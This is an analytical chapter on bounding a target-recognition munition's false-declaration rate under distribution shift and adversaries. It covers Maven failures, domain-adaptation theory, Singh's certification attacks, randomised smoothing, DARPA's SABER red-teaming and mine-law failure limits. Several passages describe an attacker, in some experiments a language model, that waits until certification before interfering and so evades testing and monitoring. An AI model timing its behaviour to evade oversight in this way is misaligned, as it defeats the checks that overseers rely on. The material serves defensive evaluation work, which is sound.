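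People with old information make the same mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to produce the coordinates, although the Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared. If those sources are right, the strike could have happened without a recogniser failing, because the intelligence predated the building's change of status.

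### One number for the difference

The total variation distance is one measure of how much two sets of conditions differ, whatever the kind of difference. It is the smallest share of test encounters that would have to change to turn the test mix into the mix in use. It is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the move to the town, 40% of all encounters change from rural day to urban and 23% from rural night to urban, so the distance is 0.63.

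An equivalent definition leads directly to a limit on the error rate. Take any group of situations and compare how often it occurs in the test and in use. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any group shows. The situations in which the munition makes a false declaration form one such group, so the gap for that group cannot be larger than the distance:

rate in use ≤ rate in test + distance.

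A munition with a test rate of 1% and a distance of 0.05 therefore errs on at most 6% of the vehicles it meets in use. If the testers are only 95% confident that the test rate is below 2%, the limit is 7% with the same confidence.

The formula holds for every weapon and every kind of shift, provided that "situation" includes the vehicle's legal status. It is this general because it assumes the worst case, in which every swapped-in encounter ends in a false declaration. That is nearly true for the civilians in military-type vehicles, where the distance of 0.02 gives a limit of 3.0% and the calculated rate was 2.8%. It is far from true for the move to the town, where the formula gives a limit of 64% and reweighting gives 4.1%.

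A different limit works better when the mix of situations changes. If no kind of situation becomes more than *c* times as common as in the test, the munition's error rate in use is at most *c* times its test rate, because the situations in which it errs also occur at most *c* times as often. Urban encounters became 4.8 times as common, so the limit is 4.8%. If a situation appears that was absent from the test, *c* is infinite and this limit is useless.

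For the move to the town, the three calculations compare as follows.

| Calculation | What someone must know | Rate in use, from measured rates | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The new share of each stratum | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Multiplying | No situation is more than 4.8 times as common | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| Adding the distance | The distance is at most 0.63 | 64% | 65% |

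Multiplying gives the lowest upper bound here, even though it uses less knowledge than reweighting, because it needs only the pooled bound. Reweighting needs three bounds to hold at the same time, which makes each one looser.

### Why the test cannot reveal the distance

Nobody can calculate the distance between the test conditions and the conditions of use from test data alone, because all the test pictures come from the test conditions. If testers flew in June, they would have the same 600 encounters whether the army sent the munition to a dry road in July or a frozen one in January, but the distance would be small in July and large in January.

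Photographs from the area of use give only limited help. No two photographs are identical, so two collections taken on the same road on the same day have no picture in common, and a direct comparison would suggest a distance of 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They use a weaker distance, which counts only the differences that the classifiers under study could detect. Researchers can estimate it from unlabelled pictures, which have no correct answer recorded. But the bound on the error also includes a term that depends on how well any single classifier could do in both the test area and the area of use, and estimating that term requires labelled pictures from both.

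People can bound how often field conditions differ from the test if they decide beforehand which differences matter. Suppose intelligence staff photograph 59 randomly chosen vehicles in the area and find none whose type or state was missing from the test. They can then say with 95% confidence that such vehicles make up at most 5% of the traffic, without running the recogniser or knowing its errors. But they are assuming that the network responds to the features they notice, and it may respond to the background, or to a pattern of shadows that no person would think to record.

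Without some assumption of this kind, the problem has no solution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learning program that has labelled examples from one place and only unlabelled ones from another. It considers three assumptions that might make the task possible: the unlabelled examples look similar in both places, some single classifier would do well in both, and the same input has the same correct answer in both. Many methods rely on the last assumption. The paper proves that this assumption, even combined with either of the others, is not enough for any program that has no labelled examples from the new place. It also constructs pairs of problems that can't be distinguished using the training data, where reweighting that data helps greatly in one and does serious damage in the other.

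Their theorems concern programs that learn. The example munition has finished learning and the question is only how often it errs, but the difficulty is much the same. Suppose a drone photographs 100 vehicles in the snow, and the frozen recogniser declares ten of them to be tanks. If all ten are tanks, it has made no false declarations. If all 100 vehicles are civilian, its false declaration rate is 10%. The pictures and declarations are identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the ten vehicles are can tell the cases apart.

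### Recognisers outside their usual conditions

Shifts of this kind have caused large failures in military software, although the public figures are rough. The best-known case is a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the target recogniser did well under ideal conditions, when its data came from a sensor searching at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor that searched for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the recogniser was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

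Simpson gave this account in a talk, without a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the failure. The test and the new conditions had almost nothing in common, which puts the total variation distance close to 1, so the formula would have allowed any result. The 90% is also worrying because designers often use the network's own score to decide when it should hold back, and in this case the score gave no warning.

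Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls such software brittle and blames training images taken too often from one angle. Armed forces have many pictures taken from above but few from other angles, and they cannot photograph foreign missile launchers as easily as a car maker can photograph pedestrians.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, puts Maven's overall accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) also draws on Bloomberg, but applies the figure of less than 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems, but gives no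 figures for them.

The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to reweight. A commander in a snowy valley could use a rate for snow, but not one that may be for sandstorms. Neither article gives a figure for human analysts in the same bad conditions, where the analysts presumably do worse too.

Moving the software to another country had a similar effect. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* describes models whose success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. If the 70% and the 30% measure the same thing, the total variation distance between conditions in the two countries must have been at least 0.4, because the rate cannot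 change by more than that distance.

Some of these figures are old, and the software has changed since. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, Kraus (2026) recalls that more than half of Maven's early detections in the field were wrong. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the performance of the targeting platform built around Maven has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that assessment measured staffing and speed, not whether the software recognises vehicles better in bad weather. It found that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

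Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a more recent estimate in the 2026 Military Times article that Air Force Times carried. He said automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged, though he considers it effective for large offensives against targets without camouflage. This is a manufacturer's impression, not a test result, and the enemy deliberately creates much of the difficulty. Still, it suggests that conditions make a large difference to current systems.

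None of these sources reports how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, so none of their figures can replace the example munition's 1% or 2%. The sources are still useful because the falls they report, of 30 or 40 percentage points, are far larger than the sampling error that a confidence level allows for.

### Whether a bound is empty outside its test

Some would conclude that a bound means nothing once the munition leaves the test range. The snow example supports this view because the test gave no information about snow-covered vehicles. The Air Force experiment also supports it, since good results from one angle did not predict results from another.

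One reply is that all weapons are used in conditions that were not tested. Engineers test a fuse at a few temperatures and trust it at those in between, because they understand how the explosive and the spring respond to heat. They have no such theory for a neural network. A recogniser that handles a lorry at viewing angles of 30 and 50 degrees will probably handle it at 40, but nobody can derive this from physics, and exceptions occur. The comparison with older weapons therefore supports a bound only in conditions close to those tested.

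Even so, the test remains useful after the move to the town. It still shows that the munition errs on at most about 10% of civilian vehicles, a bad result that an officer can use to keep the munition away. If the maker had published only the pooled 2%, without the counts for each stratum, the officer could have multiplied it by 4.8, but only if he knew that the old mix was one-sixth urban. The objection that the bound becomes empty is therefore right about new appearances and changes of status, but wrong about a new mix, as long as the maker publishes the counts.

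### Making the bound wider

Another response is to add a margin to the published figure to allow for the shift, as Vincent and colleagues do for an inexact simulator. They calculated how much confidence a bound loses without this margin when the real failure rate is higher than the simulated one. Their formula also applies when the battlefield differs from the test range.

Suppose the munition's true error rate is 1% under test conditions, and the testers calculate a 95% bound from 600 encounters. The urban share of encounters then rises from a sixth to three-eighths, which raises the true rate to 2%. The published bound covers 2% only if the test produced seven or more errors. The chance of that is 39%, so the confidence falls from 95% to 39%. If the true rate rises only to 1.5%, the confidence is 85%.

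A larger test makes the problem worse. With 6,000 encounters, the bound would usually lie just above 1% and would cover a rate of 1.5% in only about 3% of tests. Vincent and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more precise bound is more sensitive to shift. They advise against choosing an imprecise method for that reason and recommend the allowance instead.

To test this remedy, they varied how randomly a simulated robot called Ant started its runs, and calculated bounds with allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The bound held with the intended confidence whenever the real failure rate exceeded the simulated one by no more than the allowance. In another experiment, some shifts made the robot's task easier and the bound more likely to hold, although their formula, which assumes the worst case, predicted a loss of confidence.

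The weak point is the size of the allowance. Vincent and colleagues measure the shift in the weapon's results, not in the situations it meets. If each result is either an error or not, their distance is the rise in the error rate, which is what the user wants to find out. They acknowledge that specifying it may be challenging. The total variation distance measures the shift in the situations, so a person can reason about it without knowing the weapon, but the limits it gives are often too high to use. With a 6% chance of a false declaration per vehicle, a search over 20 civilian vehicles has a 71% chance of at least one. An allowance big enough to cover the reported falls in Maven's accuracy would turn a 2% bound into one of 32% or more.

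One could also measure how errors grow as conditions move further from those of the test. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, trained networks to steer a simulated car, then made the pictures brighter or darker in small steps and collected more than ten million steering predictions. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the steering became unsafe somewhere between adding 40 and adding 80. To express this as a distance, they compared how many pixels of each brightness two pictures contain. Two ordinary frames from the same simulated road overlapped by about 80%. With 40 added, which the networks could still handle, the overlap in two such pairs was 63% and 37%.

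One minus this overlap is the total variation distance between the two brightness counts. So the networks tolerated distances far larger than a few hundredths, and an allowance based on their actual errors would be much smaller than the one the general formula requires. But the experiment varied only brightness, in one simulator. A limit found by brightening pictures gives no assurance about snow or cages, which may alter the outline while leaving the brightness counts almost unchanged.

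The allowance is easiest to justify when the maker names the set of shifts it covers. For the example munition, the maker could state a bound for every mix of the three strata with at most 30% urban encounters. The worst such mix has 30% urban and 70% rural night, which gives

0.3 × 11.9% + 0.7 × 3.0% = 5.7%.

For any mix, the bound is the urban 11.9%. Both figures rest on test data, and an officer can understand what they cover. Neither covers a vehicle that looks unlike anything in the test, and widening the bound cannot change that unless the maker raises it almost to 100%.

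### The bound as a conditional promise

The most natural reading is that the maker promises only that, if the stated conditions hold, at most 2% of encounters with civilian vehicles end in a false declaration, with 95% confidence. On this reading, a shift in conditions makes the statement inapplicable rather than false, just as a watch guaranteed to 50 metres is not covered at 80 metres.

The conditions attached to a bound have to be ones that an operator can find to be unmet before launch. If the condition were only that "the vehicles resemble those in the test", the maker could answer almost any failure by saying that the vehicle did not resemble them. A pooled bound is harder to check because its conditions include the proportions, so the operator would have to establish that a sixth of the vehicles on his route are in towns. With a separate bound for each stratum, he only has to know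 which stratum he is sending the munition into.

He will sometimes be wrong. Suppose he judges an area to be rural at night, where the measured rate is 0.5%, and in one case out of ten the munition actually flies over a village with the urban rate of 5%. His real rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%,

almost double what he believes. In general, the rate in use is at most the promised rate plus the chance that the conditions fail without anyone noticing. The conditional promise therefore needs an allowance too, but for the mistakes of the person who checks, and an army can measure these in exercises.

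Some conditions take a lot of work to check. The 2% claim fails if 1.1% of civilians are in military-type vehicles. To rule out that share with 95% confidence, intelligence staff would have to establish the status of about 270 randomly chosen civilian vehicles in the area and find none of military type among them. Photographs alone would not be enough, because a military-type vehicle looks the same whether or not its driver is a civilian, so someone would have to know who drives it.

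The checks also go out of date. Light and traffic have little time to change during a five-minute search, but a munition that waits in the air for hours can start in daylight and end at night, in a stratum where the upper bound is more than twice as high. Facts about status last longer but change without any visible sign, as they did at the school in Minab. Each condition therefore needs a date after which someone must check it again, and a rule for what happens if nobody has. If lawyers approve a weapon only for certain conditions, their approval depends on the same checks.

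Records from use could reveal a shift that the checks missed. If the true rate of false declarations were 2%, four or more among the first 50 civilian vehicles would occur less than 2% of the time, so a unit that saw four would have good reason to stop. But by then the munitions may have attacked those four vehicles. The unit could instead fly the munition over the area unarmed, record its declarations, and have people establish what each vehicle was. This would be a new test under the conditions of use, and supporting the 2% claim again would take 149 independent encounters with civilian vehicles without error.

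## When an enemy chooses the conditions

Bad weather raises a recogniser's error rate, but an enemy can do so deliberately. He sees which vehicles the munitions attack and which they don't, then decides where to put his own vehicles, what they look like and what stands near them.

The error rate *p* was the chance of a false declaration in a situation drawn from the operating conditions. In war the enemy does part of the drawing. If he can act in several ways, and way *s* produces a mix of situations *D*ₛ, the munition has a separate rate for each:

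*p*(*s*) = P(*e*(*x*) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*ₛ.

When an enemy chooses the conditions *s*, the army faces the false-declaration rate *p*(*s*). An enemy who wants to waste the army's munitions or turn opinion against it looks for the conditions where *p*(*s*) is highest. An enemy who only wants to save his tanks looks for conditions in which the munition misses them, and these may raise or lower the rate of false declarations.

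A frozen recogniser also repeats its mistakes. An error rate of 1% is reassuring when situations arise by chance, but if an enemy finds a situation the recogniser gets wrong and can reproduce it, the error rate there is 100%. The total variation limit still holds, but the enemy now controls the distance between test conditions and conditions in use.

Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists enemy actions such as jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, along with coding errors. The directive requires weapons to work against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so somebody has to decide which countermeasures are practicable. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the earlier version required measures that would "ensure" weapons worked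 against such adversaries, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", which he called softer. The directive does not specify a confidence level.

### An attack that begins after the test

The stopping rule for sequential tests came from a paper by Singh. The paper's main result is that a test before use cannot limit what an attacker does afterward.

In Singh's model, a tester who cannot look inside a system watches a series of trials, each of which may end in a harmful event. At some point a rule triggers a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. An attacker can interfere with the system's inputs, sees when the certificate arrives, and keeps his access after that. A trial ends in a harmful event with probability *v* if he interferes and with the lower probability *p* if he does not.

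The attacker does nothing until the certificate arrives and interferes from then on. Up to that moment the tester sees exactly what an unattacked system would have produced, so the certificate comes at the same trial, *S*, as it would have done anyway. In a period of *n* trials, *n* − *S* remain, each with a harmful event at probability *v*. The expected number of events after certification is therefore

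*v* × E[max(*n* − *S*, 0)].

A cleverer rule does not remove the problem, because the two records are the same and a rule has nothing else to go on. The only way to keep this attacker out is to refuse certificates to sound systems too. If a sound system passes with probability of at least 1 − γ, and the certificate allows *H* more trials without inspection, the attack adds on average at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

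harmful events to those that would have happened anyway.

Suppose the example munition goes into service after its test of 600 encounters and then meets 2,000 civilian vehicles. Its true rate in the tested mix is 1%. Once it is in service, the enemy moves his tanks into towns, where the rate is 5%. A munition with a true rate of 1% passes the test 61% of the time, so the expected excess, seen from before the test, is

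2,000 × (5% − 1%) × 0.61 = 49 false declarations.

With 6,000 test encounters, the same munition would pass almost every time, and the excess would rise to 80. The longer test gives the army a better estimate of the 1% but no information about what the enemy will do. In this case, the army would at least have had a warning from the separate urban figure. For a deception that never occurred in the test, *v* could be anything up to 100%.

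Singh also proves that the attacker's best plan against the sequential rule is to wait, because every error caused during the test delays the certificate. The proof assumes that interference uses no resources, has no limit and leaves no lasting effects. Singh says anyone applying the result to physical objects would first have to show that these assumptions hold. An army short of time and materials would not meet them, so its attack would probably be weaker. The first result assumes only that the enemy can keep up the rate *v*.

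The battlefield fits the rest of the model rather well. The enemy is not on the test range, so he doesn't have to hide his plans from the testers, and he learns that the munition passed its tests when it is used against him.

The experiments show that an attacker can exploit this timing, though none of them tested anything like a tank recogniser. In a simulation of robots that plan together, interference began soon after the certificate was issued, and the robots' commands brought them too close together in 34 of the 36 later episodes. The certificate had required only three clean trials because it had to rule out only event rates of 88% or higher, a setting that Singh does not propose as a safety limit. In a benchmark of software agents doing banking tasks, Singh continued each of 48 certified runs from the same point, once with interference and once without. The continuations with interference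 produced 96 security violations in 192 tasks, and the others produced none in 191.

Hiding the moment of certification helped only partly. Singh had a language model play the attacker and, instead of telling it when certification happened, gave it hints that were right 80% of the time. During the test, the model estimated a 7% chance that certification had already happened, and afterwards it estimated 74%. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. However, the interval for the difference included zero when Singh counted the undefined outcomes in the least favourable way.

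### The cost of excluding a slightly higher rate

An enemy could also raise the error rate by a small amount, hoping that nobody notices. Singh calculates how many trials a tester needs to tell a reference rate *p*₀ from a slightly higher rate *q*. On average the test takes at least

*d* / [*p*₀ log(*p*₀/*q*) + (1 − *p*₀) log((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *q*))]

trials, where *d* depends only on how rarely the test may give a wrong answer. The denominator measures how much one trial reveals about the difference, and it shrinks with the square of the gap between the rates.

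For a robot task with a reference rate of 45%, excluding a rate of 55% takes at least 230 trials on average, and excluding 46% takes about 22,942. Singh's experiment had 40 trials. For the example munition, a 5% risk of error in each direction gives a *d* of 2.65. Distinguishing a false declaration rate of 1% from one of 2% then takes at least 850 encounters, and distinguishing 1% from 1.1% takes about 56,000. Over 56,000 encounters, the higher of those last two rates would cause 56 more false declarations.

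Singh considers several changes to the assessment. A stricter test strengthens only the claim about the tested rate. Dividing a fixed number of trials among more strata leaves fewer trials in each. Postponing the certificate to the end of a period removes the exposure within that period but not after it. Continued observation, a certificate that the tester can revoke, and limits on what the attacker can reach do help.

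### Bounds against every small change

Another answer is to prove that no change an enemy makes to a picture, up to a given size, can alter the recogniser's output. A recogniser with such a proof is certifiably robust on that picture. The size of a change is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

One common method, randomised smoothing, runs the recogniser on many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins a share *a* of the copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

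σ × Φ⁻¹(*a*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and a share of 99%, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. Since the share is itself an estimate from random copies, this guarantee also needs a confidence level.

Testers can use such guarantees to calculate a bound. Suppose the munition judges each vehicle from one picture. The testers count a failure when it makes a false declaration, or when it correctly ignores a vehicle but has no guarantee for that picture. If the 600 encounters contain six failures of the first kind and 24 of the second, the total is 30, and the upper bound is 6.7%. The maker can then claim, with 95% confidence, that false declarations will occur in at most 6.7% of encounters drawn from the stated conditions, no matter how an enemy alters the pictures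 within the size limit.

But the limit is very small. In a black-and-white picture of 200 by 200 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.003 already exceeds a length of 0.58, and 0.003 is less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The driving networks that Sikar and Garcez tested coped with brightness changes of 40 steps. A tarpaulin changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. Changes too faint for a person to see matter when someone tampers with digital files, but armies hide vehicles with changes that anyone can see from close up. Researchers can certify networks against other kinds of change, such as rotation or a patch of limited area, but each guarantee covers only one kind of change. Singh mentions CertVLA, a 2026 defence of this type for robots that act on camera images.

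The 6.7% still depends on the assumption that encounters occur at random, and it covers only the recogniser. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs a DARPA programme on attacks against battlefield AI, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that such work had been "overly focused on the model". He listed the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links as other places where an enemy can interfere.

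### Error rates from a red team

A red team plays the enemy during a test, and its results can be reported alongside the ordinary error rate. Bastian's programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build such a team for AI that guides ground vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have known since 2014 how to manipulate AI through its inputs, but nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. An attack success rate measured in a laboratory may therefore overstate how often an enemy would succeed.

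The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail its mission. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, divides the system's performance under attack by its performance without attack to get *P*. He adds the normalised time *T* and cost *C* of preparing the attack, gives each a weight θ, and defines the red team's effectiveness as

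*R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*).

If *P* is 0.5, *T* is 0.2, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is 3. If better attacks lower *P* to 0.3, *R* rises 25%, to 3.75. The team's last experiment in each exercise should score 40% higher than its first.

Time and cost belong in such a report, because an attack that takes a month to prepare is less dangerous than one that takes an hour. But an officer cannot learn how many false declarations to expect from a single figure that combines time, cost and damage, and the same *R* could come from a cheap, weak attack or an expensive, damaging one. Bastian calls 1/*R* a proxy for the operational security risk, although by his formula 1/*R* falls as attacks get cheaper and do more damage. Vehicle speed and mission success don't measure attacks on civilians, so for a weapon like the example munition, a red team would have to record false declarations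 separately.

SABER has contracts but no published results so far. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for software and field tests.

Even a good red-team error rate sets only a lower bound on the danger from an enemy. Suppose a red team makes the example munition err on 12 of 100 civilian vehicles. With 95% confidence, the error rate under that attack is at least 7%, and an enemy with the same access and skill could do as well. An enemy might also do better, because the team tried only the attacks it thought of. SABER's experiments last at least seven days each, whereas an enemy may study a weapon for years. For the same reason, a team that fails to cause any errors has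 shown mainly that its own attacks did not work. An ordinary test sets an upper bound on the error rate, but only for conditions that no enemy has chosen.

### Approvals that expire and errors counted in use

Since the excess in Singh's formula grows in proportion to *H*, an approval that expires sooner allows less harm. If the example munition's approval lapses after 500 encounters instead of 2,000, the enemy who moves into towns causes 20 extra false declarations rather than 80 before the next review. The limit should be set in encounters rather than months, because a munition may meet more vehicles in a week of fighting than in a year of patrols.

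Renewal helps only if the new evidence reflects what the enemy is doing now. If the testers repeat the old test on the old range, the munition passes again, and after four approvals the excess is back at 80. The testers would need recordings from the front, or a red team that copies the enemy's latest methods.

Counting errors in use provides such evidence continuously. A unit that checks the count after every encounter needs a rule designed for continual checking, just as testers do, and Singh offers one. After each encounter, staff calculate how much better the record fits each of many higher error rates than the promised rate, and average the results into one score. They withdraw the weapon for good when the score reaches 20. If the true rate never exceeds the promised one, the chance of a wrong withdrawal is at most 5% over the whole period, however often they check.

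For a promised rate of 2%, five false declarations in 50 encounters give a score of about 7, and six give about 48. Because the rule allows continuous checking, it reacts later than a single planned check, which would treat four in 50 as alarming.

In Singh's trials of 24 banking tasks per run, the attacker was a language model that could see both the rule and the current score. The rule cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run. Much of this reduction came from ending runs early, after about 12 tasks on average. Violations per task carried out fell from 50% to 31%. None of the 48 runs without an attack set off an alarm.

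Singh also proves a limit on the harm that any attacker can do before withdrawal. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, not in proportion to it. For 2,000 encounters and a promised rate of 2%, the formula allows about 152 false declarations on top of the 40 that the promise permits. The true worst case is lower. In one robot task, it was 13.7 extra events over 100 trials, compared with a guaranteed limit of 21.6. But the army would still learn of the attack by hitting civilian vehicles.

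The proof requires trustworthy records of every outcome, and a battlefield rarely provides them. The munition destroys itself when it attacks, the wreck may lie behind enemy lines, and vehicles it did not attack leave no record unless it transmits its sensor data. If half the false declarations go unreported, a true rate of 4% looks like 2%, and the score gives no reason to stop. An enemy who controls the ground can also tamper with the evidence.

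The enemy can also exploit the rule itself. If a few errors take the munition out of service, he may find it easier to provoke them than to shoot munitions down. He can force a withdrawal this way only if he can make the munition attack civilian vehicles, and an army that knows he can do so has good reason to stop using it in that place until the recogniser improves, even if it objects to giving him that power over its weapons.

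### Publishing the weak points

Outsiders can check a bound only if they know the operating conditions, but a document that states those conditions also shows an enemy where the weapon is weak. Anyone who reads the example munition's table learns that the munition errs ten times as often in towns as in the countryside at night, and that nobody tested it in snow.

DARPA has settled this conflict in favour of secrecy in its SABER programme. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme is classified as secret, that participants in its exercises need a security clearance, and that DARPA must approve any publication. SABER's measurements of how battlefield AI fails under attack may therefore never reach anyone outside the government and its contractors.

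GARD, an earlier DARPA programme on deceiving machine learning, publicly released its test tools and data. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, compares the field with cryptography, where openness about methods has improved the technology. The comparison works for test methods, but less well for the weaknesses of a particular weapon. A good cipher is designed to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, and a target recogniser has no key to keep secret. Once the enemy knows what the recogniser mistakes for a tank, the army has to retrain it and test it again.

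SABER's design suggests a way to measure how much secrecy protects a weapon. The red team will attack with different amounts of information about the system, from full access to none. If it causes errors in 12% of encounters with full access and 11% with none, publication would do the army little harm. If the figures are 12% and 2%, secrecy protects the weapon while it lasts, but that may not be long. Operators need the conditions before every launch, so many people must have the document, and an enemy can recover unexploded munitions or watch what the weapons attack. A careful maker would therefore state the error rate for an enemy with full access.

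A state that keeps test details secret from the public could show the full conditions and counts to a small group of cleared examiners who do not work for the maker, and publish their verdict along with the test method. It could also deposit the conditions with them before the test, so that nobody can rewrite them after a failure. Other states would still have to trust the examiners. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, finds that proposals for governing military AI rarely address attacks on the systems.

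Even perfect examiners would leave part of the conflict unresolved. If an army keeps the munition out of towns to spare civilians, tanks are safe from it there, and the enemy will find this out whether or not anyone publishes the rule.

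## Failure rates and dispersion in existing weapons law

States have not agreed on an acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons, but some have accepted numerical limits for older weapons. One CCW protocol limits how many landmines may remain dangerous after a set time, and the United States once adopted a limit for unexploded cluster bomblets. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has also assessed figures for how widely rockets and shells scatter. All these numbers describe physical processes, such as fuse failure or wind drift, whereas a learned recogniser makes errors for other reasons.

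### Mines that have to stop working

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the CCW limits failure rates for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which are designed to injure people and are scattered from a distance by artillery, rockets or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable when a component such as a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas.

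If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most 1% of those, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%, the 120-day limit. If only 2% fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in up to 5% of those.

The 1% applies only to mines whose first mechanism has already failed, and these may differ from the rest. A battery too cold to fire the self-destruct charge on day 30 may recover in spring with most of its energy left, in which case the mines that outlast the first mechanism would also be the most likely to outlast the second. A flat battery has the opposite effect if the mine needs power to detonate, because the mine can then neither destroy itself nor hurt anyone. The second limit covers both cases because it is based on how many mines still work, whatever the reason.

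The protocol specifies no test method, sample size or confidence level. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that at most one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days, a manufacturer would need to test 2,995 mines and find that all of them had stopped working by then. Testing the two mechanisms separately would take far fewer mines. If 36 mines all self-destruct and the backup works in another 368, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the two failure rates are at most 10% and 1%, which multiply to one in a thousand. But the second test requires disabling the self-destruct mechanism, and mines disabled by a technician may not behave like mines that failed in the cold.

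The missing confidence level could cause a dispute. Suppose 8 of 100 mines fail to destroy themselves in a test. The measured rate of 8% is within the limit, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 14%, which exceeds it. One state could call the mine lawful based on the first figure while another rejected it based on the second, and the protocol has no rule for choosing between them. States' annual reports cover their steps to meet the technical requirements, and states agree to consult each other about disagreements, but the protocol doesn't provide for inspectors. New mines must be marked with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number, so people who find many live mines from one batch can trace them.

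The limits are nevertheless binding. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, and the United Nations' status page, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists 106 parties. States could postpone the limits for older mines by up to nine years, after which the protocol prohibits using remotely delivered anti-personnel mines that do not comply. A single mine that still works on day 121 is not in itself a breach, just as a single false declaration does not disprove a probabilistic bound.

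However, the limits concern only how long a mine stays dangerous. During its first 30 days, a mine that meets both of them will injure a child as readily as a soldier. The protocol addresses that danger through measures such as a ban on indiscriminate placement and duties to warn civilians and record where the mines are. It does not limit how often a mine may explode under the wrong person, whereas a limit on false declarations would set such a limit for the example munition. For remotely delivered mines against vehicles, which are the most similar to an anti-armour munition, the protocol sets no figures and requires an effective mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

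### The American 1% limit

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases many small explosive submunitions. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), the US Department of Defense adopted a policy in 2008 to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less after 2018. A new policy in November 2017 essentially reversed the old one. Commanders may now use munitions that miss the 1% standard in extreme situations to meet immediate combat needs. The department set no new deadline and will keep its existing stocks until it has "enhanced and more reliable munitions" with the same capabilities. A later edition of the report, which also covers cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, lists no newer policy.

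The 1% standard therefore remains, but commanders may set it aside. The department could change it alone, but no single party to the mine protocol can change that protocol's 10% limit. Another CCW protocol, on explosive remnants of war, relies on voluntary measures. Its preamble refers to "voluntary best practices" for making munitions more reliable (UK government, *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, 2023).

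A dud rate also depends on where testers measure it. Many bomblets explode when they strike something hard, and mud, snow or branches can soften the blow. Suppose a type fails on 1% of impacts on a firm test range and on 6% in mud. If a third of the bomblets in a war land in mud, the rate is

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 6% = 2.7%.

The type passes a 1% test but leaves nearly three times as many duds in use, even though the fuse is unchanged. The calculation is the same as for the example munition when the front moves into a town.

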